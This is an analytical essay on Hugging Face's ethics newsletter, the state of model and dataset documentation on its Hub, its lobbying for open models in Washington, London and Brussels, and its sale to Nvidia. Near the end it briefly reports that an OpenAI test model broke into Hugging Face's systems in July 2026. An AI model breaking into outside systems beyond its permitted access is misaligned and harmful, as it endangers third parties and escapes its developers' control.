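It is hard to decide how often an image model should draw women in each profession. Women hold 7.5% of the jobs in the professions with the fewest women, so a model that copied the workforce would draw a woman in about one portrait in thirteen and help to make the work look male. Drawing equal numbers would mean that somebody had chosen to show a society that doesn't exist. Copying the workforce also involves a choice, because someone has to pick the country and the year. Drawing more diverse people can also produce historical errors. In February 2024, Google's Gemini model drew racially diverse German soldiers of the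 Nazi era, and the company suspended the model's ability to generate pictures of people. Wan and colleagues cite the Gemini controversy as evidence that current methods for reducing bias fall short.

But the dilemma covers fewer cases than issue #4 suggests. The systems in Stable Bias mostly exaggerated society's imbalances rather than copying them. Someone who wants accurate pictures and someone who wants equal ones can agree that 6% is too low for professions in which women hold 47% of the jobs. A designer can also override a default by changing the prompt, so a poor default does limited damage there.

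Neither ideal helps with the police sketch, because the face should come from the witness. A model that fills in details the witness didn't mention adds made-up evidence, even if those details are perfectly diverse.

### Issue #6: what makes data good?

In issue #6, Hugging Face defined good data as data fit for its intended purpose. Ghosh and Kaffee, who wrote the issue, began with Google's AI search, which recommended putting glue on pizza after Google had struck a deal for Reddit's content. Their definition explains the failure well, because a Reddit joke is good data for studying humour on Reddit but not for answering cooking questions.

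Ghosh and Kaffee wrote that data should be relevant to the task, comprehensive enough to cover the situations the system will be used in, and up to date, and that the people selecting it should try to mitigate its biases. For their heart-disease model, relevance means keeping medication doses and leaving out phone numbers and addresses. Comprehensiveness would mean including enough patients of each sex and from different backgrounds, and timeliness would mean using records that reflect current treatments. These aims can conflict. Leaving out addresses, for example, makes it harder to check whether rural patients are missing from the records. Ghosh and Kaffee didn't explain how to trade one aim against another, so developers still have to judge for themselves when a dataset is good enough.

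Some of their advice has experimental support, summarised in *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026). Removing duplicate texts makes a language model less likely to repeat its training data word for word, and reduces the overlap between training data and tests. The age, mix and filtering of the data affect performance, and some of these effects persist after further training.

The issue mostly asserts its other claims without evidence. Ghosh and Kaffee cited the release of the language model Yi 1.5 as recent evidence that better data improves results, but developers usually change several things in a new release. They wrote that diverse data "prevents overfitting", where a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones. Diverse data helps, but a large enough model can memorise it too. They also said that cleaner, smaller datasets save energy and that well-documented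 data could significantly ease AI's reproducibility crisis, but gave no figures for either claim.

The most serious gap is in the advice on filtering, which Ghosh and Kaffee recommended as a way to raise quality. One of their examples was OBELICS, a collection of images and text whose makers removed pictures if the owners had opted out, used classifiers to exclude sexual content and allowed no image to appear more than ten times. But the regulars had reported a year earlier that filtering DALL-E 2's data could make bias worse. Islam and Zaman also cite an audit of C4, a large collection of web text, which found that its filters disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. Anyone who follows issue #6 therefore has reason to check what a filter removed as well as what it kept.

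Ghosh and Kaffee were cautiously positive about synthetic data, which is data generated by a model. It is cheap, avoids some privacy problems and can be tailored to a need. But the generator can pass on its own biases, and a model trained on too much of its output may "collapse", becoming tuned to artificial patterns. They advised developers to mark generated content, combine it with real data and validate the result. This advice is sensible for the heart-disease model. Synthetic patient records pose little privacy risk, but a generator trained on few records of young women with heart disease may produce few such records or include the wrong symptoms. The issue doesn't say how much synthetic data is too much or what the validation should involve.

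### Does anyone fill in the cards?

These issues of the newsletter all call for documentation. Its regular contributors wanted developers to publish bias results alongside their image models, and Ghosh and Kaffee recommended dataset cards. By the time issue #6 came out, researchers had counted how many people on the Hub provided such documentation.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111, or about 43%. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) arrived at a similar 40% for models and 28% for datasets. Where a card existed, it usually covered training and often omitted what a cautious user would most want to know:

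| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues searched for keywords, so they may have missed information under unusual headings. About 85% of the environmental sections came from tools that train a model and write part of its card automatically. This suggests Hugging Face could improve documentation more by filling in sections automatically than by encouraging people to write them.

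Many models without cards have hardly any users, so their missing cards do little harm. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads in 2022. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 2.67 million public models in February 2026. After they removed recent and very small uploads, 967,002 remained, of which only 66,909 had at least two likes. But even popular models can have thin documentation. Liang and colleagues found that 61 of the 100 most downloaded models with cards had no section on limitations.

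Risks get the least attention. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) found that of 456,545 usable models examined in June 2024, 15.9% documented an evaluation and 2.2% documented risks. Among 7,902 open-source models with enough information to analyse, developers who reported evaluations were more likely to discuss risks too. But among the 789 models on Hugging Face's own leaderboard for language models, where position depends on accuracy and not on disclosing failures, higher scorers were less likely to discuss risks.

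Datasets show the same pattern. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 58% of the Hub's 24,065 datasets had a card in March 2023, but nearly half of those cards were empty. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in every recommended section. However, the part on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

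A completed card can also be wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced popular datasets to their sources and found that 66% of the Hugging Face licences it analysed belonged in a different category of permitted use, often a stricter one. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) found further errors, including ambiguous references to other models and data, and recommended automatic checks for inconsistencies.

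### Do cards bring more downloads?

If good model cards attracted users, developers would have a selfish reason to write them. Liang and colleagues tested whether cards increase downloads by adding them to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, taking about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models they had left alone.

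Average weekly downloads rose by 29% in the second batch, of 16 models, but by only 2.2% in the first batch, of 26, about the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak, because they added the second batch only a week later, so its three weeks included Thanksgiving too. Using a comparison group should also have removed much of any holiday effect. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer cards, but that may be because developers document models more carefully when people already use them. So it is unproven that the cards increased downloads.

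Downloads are also an odd way to judge a limitations section, because a useful one can reduce them. For example, a hospital might read that a model performs badly on older patients and rightly decide not to use it.

### Training data

Issue #6 treated transparency about data as the basis for outside scrutiny, but downloads have since shifted toward models with less transparent data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, combined Hugging Face's download records with details that annotators had collected about the most popular models. The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed their training data and made it available fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Ghosh and Kaffee were co-authors.

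These percentages count downloads, so the fall could partly reflect users switching models, even if no developer became more secretive. Islam and Zaman's audit avoids this problem by comparing successive releases within the same families of language models. They scored 41 releases on 24 points about pretraining, the main stage at which a model learns from text. Disclosure fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons between one release and the next, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first language model to 3 for V4-Flash. Meta listed the sources of the first Llama model's data and their proportions, but published no equivalent for later versions. Some of the declines may be due to poor paperwork, because a release got no credit for an older description unless its developer stated that it still applied.

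The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24. The 14 releases whose developers also shared substantial data and code averaged 16.07, partly because of how Islam and Zaman defined the groups. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) still found that open developers as a whole were more transparent than average. The average score for all companies fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 that year, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had added new questions and new companies. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

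Developers have reasons to keep their data private. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that web data often contains copyrighted or personal material, so publishing it exposes a developer to legal claims while the law remains unsettled. Proprietary data can also improve a model, and some otherwise transparent developers now publish most, but not all, of their data. A better card template won't change those incentives, which strengthens the case for raising documentation with governments, as Hugging Face did in its 2023 response to a US consultation on AI accountability.

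## How did Hugging Face argue for openness to governments and against closed labs?

Hugging Face told governments that outsiders can inspect open models more easily than closed ones, and that openness stops a few large companies from controlling AI. It made this case in Washington, London and Brussels in 2023, the year of issue #5, and has continued to make it since, with less emphasis on ethics and more on American competitiveness. The inspection argument is strong, but it often justifies less than publishing a model to everyone. The argument about concentrated power became awkward in September 2026, when the company agreed to sell itself to Nvidia.

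### Delangue's testimony

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, appeared before the science committee of the US House of Representatives on 22 June 2023. Delangue (2023), in *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, began by arguing that people with access to a model and its training data can audit it, find its risks and develop safeguards. His best example was research on watermarks, hidden signals that identify text as machine-written. Researchers at the University of Maryland had done this work on OPT, a language model that Meta had published.

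He added that closed systems can hide illegal or harmful data from researchers, auditors and democratic institutions. He also objected that a few rich organisations dominated the field and gave little or no access to their new systems, even when those systems built on open research. He wanted policy to help many people find uses for AI, not only to help "a select few organizations" build more capable models.

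Delangue wrote that a fully open system can attract malicious actors and that every system needs safeguards, whatever its level of access. He linked to issue #3 and summarised ethical openness for the committee, which made the newsletter part of the company's case to Congress. He also asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes guidance on AI risk, and for the National AI Research Resource, a public programme to give researchers computing power and data.

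One of Delangue's figures looks wrong. He cited more than 250,000 model cards on Hugging Face's platform as proof that the company led by example. He told the committee the same day that users had shared over 200,000 models, so nearly every model would have needed a card. Eight months earlier, Liang and colleagues had found cards for only 43% of models. Delangue may have been counting model pages, including empty ones.

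### What the Stanford comparison measured

In his testimony to Congress, Delangue cited a week-old study as evidence against closed labs. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) assessed ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people build on. Delangue said that Hugging Face's BigScience was the only one to score above 75%, while Anthropic and two others scored below 25%.

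The Stanford researchers had found 22 relevant requirements in the European Parliament's draft and kept the 12 that they could judge from public information. Three were about data, two about computing resources, four about the model itself and three about its deployment. They gave each developer 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48. BigScience's BLOOM got 36 and Anthropic got 7, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). BLOOM's score is exactly 75% of the maximum, so "above" was a small exaggeration.

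Many of the scored requirements are about disclosure, such as whether a developer reports the copyrighted material it trained on or the energy it used. Even on risk, the researchers relied on what companies had chosen to publish. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, told Axios that developers often do not disclose how well their safeguards work, so "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are". Anthropic's 7 points therefore show that it had published little about its model Claude, but do not show that Claude was more dangerous than BLOOM.

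Closed developers did better on deployment, where Google's PaLM 2 got 11 points out of 12. Bommasani and colleagues explained that an open release makes it hard to monitor or control what people do with a model. EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes its models, got 19 out of 20 for data and computing. Delangue mentioned this score but not PaLM 2's.

In writing, he concluded only that open systems "can be more compliant" with regulation, which is fair. But when he spoke at the hearing, whose official record is the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he cited BLOOM's result as an example of "safer AI thanks to openness", which the study can't support. The researchers thanked Irene Solaiman, a co-author of issue #3, for feedback, but they published their reasons for every grade, so anyone can check for favouritism.

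### Washington, London and Brussels

Ten days before the hearing, Hugging Face had answered a consultation on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration* gives its three recommendations:

- Accountability should cover every stage of development. A check at deployment alone encourages developers to look compliant while deeper problems go untouched until they do harm.
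- Internal requirements, such as good documentation, should go together with access for outsiders, who can verify what the developer has written.
- Researchers, advocacy groups, journalists and policymakers should take part as well as developers.

The case for outside verification looks even better now, given how many of the Hub's dataset licences later turned out to be wrong.

Hugging Face called its approach "responsible openness" in this response, while Delangue said "ethical openness" ten days later. The company used "ethical openness" again that September, but its policy page, which lists filings up to March 2026, still uses "responsible openness." The different wording doesn't seem to reflect a change of policy.

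In September, Hugging Face's *written evidence (LLM0019)* to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models compared three ways to release a model. A fully closed model misses out on outside expertise. A model offered through its developer's service can still produce disinformation, but the developer can learn from users. A fully open model supports broader research but risks misuse. The company suggested proportionate duties based on a system's sector, risk and popularity. Popularity is a sensible test for a chatbot with millions of users, but it works poorly for a deepfake model, which a single user can turn against somebody.

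Hugging Face had already lobbied the EU in April 2023, together with GitHub, EleutherAI, Wikimedia and four other organisations. Their joint letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, concerned a draft that exempted open-source AI components from the AI Act unless someone deployed them commercially or in a high-risk system. The signatories thought much of this reasonable but objected to a further clause that denied the exemption to every general-purpose model. EleutherAI had recently released 16 model designs in 154 versions each so that scientists could study them, and the clause would have required nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database. This is a good argument against the clause, since EleutherAI wasn't running a service with any of the models.

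The draft exemption only encouraged open developers to publish model cards. Meanwhile, Hugging Face was telling American officials that documentation was essential to accountability, and it later suggested to the Lords that governments could require it. The two positions are compatible if a business turns the model into a product, because that business would have to meet the Act's requirements. They are less compatible when someone downloads a model to misuse it at home, because no such business is involved.

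### Do auditors need the weights?

Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had run machine learning accountability at Twitter, also wanted outsiders to examine AI systems. But she asked the committee for model access and legal protection for independent researchers, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed to give the British government access to their models. If auditors have this kind of access, they can examine a model without its developer publishing the weights (the trained parameters). Delangue moved too quickly in his testimony from the value of inspection to the value of open release.

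Hugging Face gave a fuller answer in March 2024, when the NTIA asked about open-weight models. It listed work that an auditor cannot do reliably through a developer's own service. Measuring a model's energy use requires running it on controlled hardware. Tests of what a model has memorised often need internal data that the service doesn't provide. The developer can also switch to another version, or rewrite users' prompts before they reach the model, and an auditor may never know. Stable Bias had run into that last problem with DALL-E 2.

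This is a convincing case against relying on ordinary customer access, but it doesn't justify letting everyone download everything, because a developer could give the weights to vetted researchers. Hugging Face partly accepted this, saying that an independent organisation could use gating to give a wide range of researchers access without releasing a model to the public. It insisted that auditors should include people with no ties to the developer, which is important because a lab that chooses its own auditors can leave out its critics.

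### Can a host undo a release?

At the 2023 hearing, Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, feared that people could use the largest models to develop cyber or biological weapons. He wanted developers to test such models before publishing their weights because "we're unable to take it back". Delangue replied that secrecy slows the United States more than China. That may be true, but it doesn't address the difficulty of recalling a published model.

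Hugging Face gave a better reply in 2024, when it argued that a closed lab can delete its model but has a strong reason not to if customers' products depend on it. A platform hosting an open model can use measures like those in issue #3, or steer users to a safer model, "drastically reducing availability". The company admitted that a host has little power over models that people share directly with one another. It also argued that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one, so keeping a model private only delays its spread.

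This is a reasonable answer for a carelessly released model, where fewer downloads probably mean less harm. It fails if one copy in the wrong hands could cause a catastrophe. A delay is also more useful than Hugging Face acknowledged, because others can use the time to prepare defences.

The same response said that open weights are riskier than a model behind a company's service only when three conditions hold: the misuse requires fine-tuning (further training) that the service doesn't offer, software can recognise the harmful output, and the service's safeguards withstand simple tricks. Closing a model does little to prevent scam emails, because software can't reliably tell them from other emails. Sexual deepfakes come much closer to meeting the conditions, because a user can fine-tune a model on photographs of the victim and a filter can recognise nudity.

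Hugging Face effectively accepted this. It called non-consensual intimate imagery "the most serious and pressing risk" of new foundation models and said that models built for such harm were most like malware. It said this more than a year before 404 Media found 5,000 models of real people on the Hub, which makes the company's slow response harder to excuse.

Matheny and Hugging Face also disagreed about which models to watch. He wanted companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations. Hugging Face answered that the most concerning models fell well below proposed thresholds. It was right about deepfakes, since an abusive image model can be small. A computing threshold makes more sense for Matheny's worry about abilities that might appear first in the largest models.

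Closed labs can lose control of models too. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026) recalled that an OpenAI test model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, which raised cybersecurity concerns. Keeping a model's weights private does not protect outsiders if the model can reach their computers. But a lab can shut down its own test model after such an incident, which it could not do if strangers had downloaded copies.

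### From ethics to competitiveness

By March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the emphasis had changed. Hugging Face (2025) organised its response around open ecosystems, efficient and reliable adoption, and security. It repeated its requests for public computing, a stronger NIST, documentation and evaluations that outsiders can check. But it did not use the phrase "ethical openness" or mention bias or intimate imagery.

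In its newer arguments, Hugging Face said that publishers were selling data to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, which threatened to shut out small open developers. It argued that smaller models could save energy and spread AI to companies that couldn't afford the largest systems, and that organisations with sensitive information could run open-weight models on computers cut off from any network. It also compared model cards to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that helps security teams find weaknesses.

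The audience explains much of this. Solaiman and Jernite, who had signed issue #3, wrote the 2025 response with Ghosh, so the company hadn't simply replaced its ethicists with lobbyists. It had also tailored its description of itself to its audience before. The letter to Brussels described Hugging Face as a company based in France and the US with its largest office in Paris, while the White House was told it was "a community-driven U.S. company".

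It was also more polite about closed labs, calling open and proprietary innovation complementary. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face submits open source blueprint challenging big tech* still presented Hugging Face's plan as a rival to the one from OpenAI, which had called for minimal oversight.

Some of the new evidence was poor. Hugging Face wrote that $4 billion invested in open systems "could potentially generate $8 trillion in value" for the companies using them. In 2024 it had cited the research behind these numbers, which estimated the value of existing open-source software at over $4 billion on the supply side, roughly what it costs to write, and $8.8 trillion on the demand side, roughly what it is worth to its users. The second figure is much larger because many companies use the same programs. It doesn't follow that new investment would earn a similar return, least of all from AI models,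 which can be expensive to train and run. The company also wrote that its OlympicCoder model beat Anthropic's latest Claude, in mathematics according to one passage and in coding according to another. A specialised model's win in its own field is weak evidence that open models in general have caught up.

Hugging Face lists filings from early 2026 on scientific research (January), the security of AI agents (February) and the Genesis Mission, a US programme for AI in science (March). In the March response, Hugging Face (2026) cited its Hugging Science initiative, which has more than 700 active researchers, as proof that open infrastructure helps institutions of all sizes take part in science. The company has argued for wide access since 2023 and has extended that argument to new subjects.

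### Who profits from openness?

Hugging Face had a financial interest in the policies it argued for. Shahin Farshchi, who testified alongside Delangue, was a partner at Lux Capital, the investment firm that led the company's latest funding round. The exemption that Hugging Face sought in Brussels would also have reassured its users that sharing a model on the Hub did not count as putting it on the market.

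Hugging Face's interest in openness showed in an exchange about copyright. Delangue told the committee that some people compared Hugging Face to a giant library. He suggested that society could accept the use of copyrighted work in open models, because they serve the public good, and should treat private commercial use differently. But a business can download an open model and sell a product based on it, and Hugging Face is a business. This is a reason to check claims like the 2,000-fold return before repeating them, though it doesn't make Hugging Face's arguments false, and closed labs have an equally obvious interest in secrecy.

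Representative Ted Lieu doubted that openness would pay at all, and asked how America could stay ahead, or how AI companies could make money, if competitors were free to copy their work. Delangue answered that published research had made America the leader, and that the T in ChatGPT stands for the transformer, a design from an open paper. But Lieu had no objection to open research. He was asking about giving away the product, and Delangue didn't really answer that. Hugging Face's sale price has since shown that hosting open models can be very valuable, but hosting is a different business from building models and giving them away.

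Farshchi praised open source, but he worried that start-ups' need for computing was entrenching Google, Amazon and Microsoft. He said that the most advanced generative models cost over $100 million to train, and that Google and Microsoft were investing in start-ups on condition that they spent the money on the investor's computing. A start-up that published its model might still depend on one of those companies to build the next. His remedy was public computing, which Hugging Face also supported. In 2024, Hugging Face conceded that weights can be available without being accessible to people who lack the hardware or skill to run them. It also pointed out that developers had adapted open models to run on a single graphics card or even an ordinary processor, though this doesn't help people who want to train a large model from scratch.

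### The sale to Nvidia

Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world, makes the chips on which much of this computing depends. It finalised its agreement to buy Hugging Face on 2 September 2026 and announced it the next day. Nvidia is paying about $11.9 billion for the company and about $1 billion in equity to keep its staff, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). Huang wrote that Delangue, who had warned Congress about a few dominant organisations three years earlier, had approached him to offer the company.

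Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) described Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face as part of a push to increase its control over AI software and development tools. Nvidia was already the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models. In July it had published an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which linked open weights to the success of open-source software, as Hugging Face had done for years. Nvidia can give models away because it sells the chips that people need to run them.

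Huang's promise that developers will not need Nvidia's hardware addresses the most obvious danger, but a promise in a company announcement is easier to abandon than a binding commitment to a regulator. Even if Nvidia keeps that promise, it could favour itself in less visible ways, such as ranking its own models higher or making new features work on its chips first. Stan reported that US officials want to know whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, and the Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for years.

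Matheny worried that nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it, but here that helps users, because it limits what Nvidia can withdraw. A competitor could also host copies of many of the models, though it would have to attract the Hub's users and rebuild its discussions, documentation and moderation. Open weights make it hard for one company to take models away from the public, but they do much less to stop one company from owning the place where nearly everyone goes to find them.
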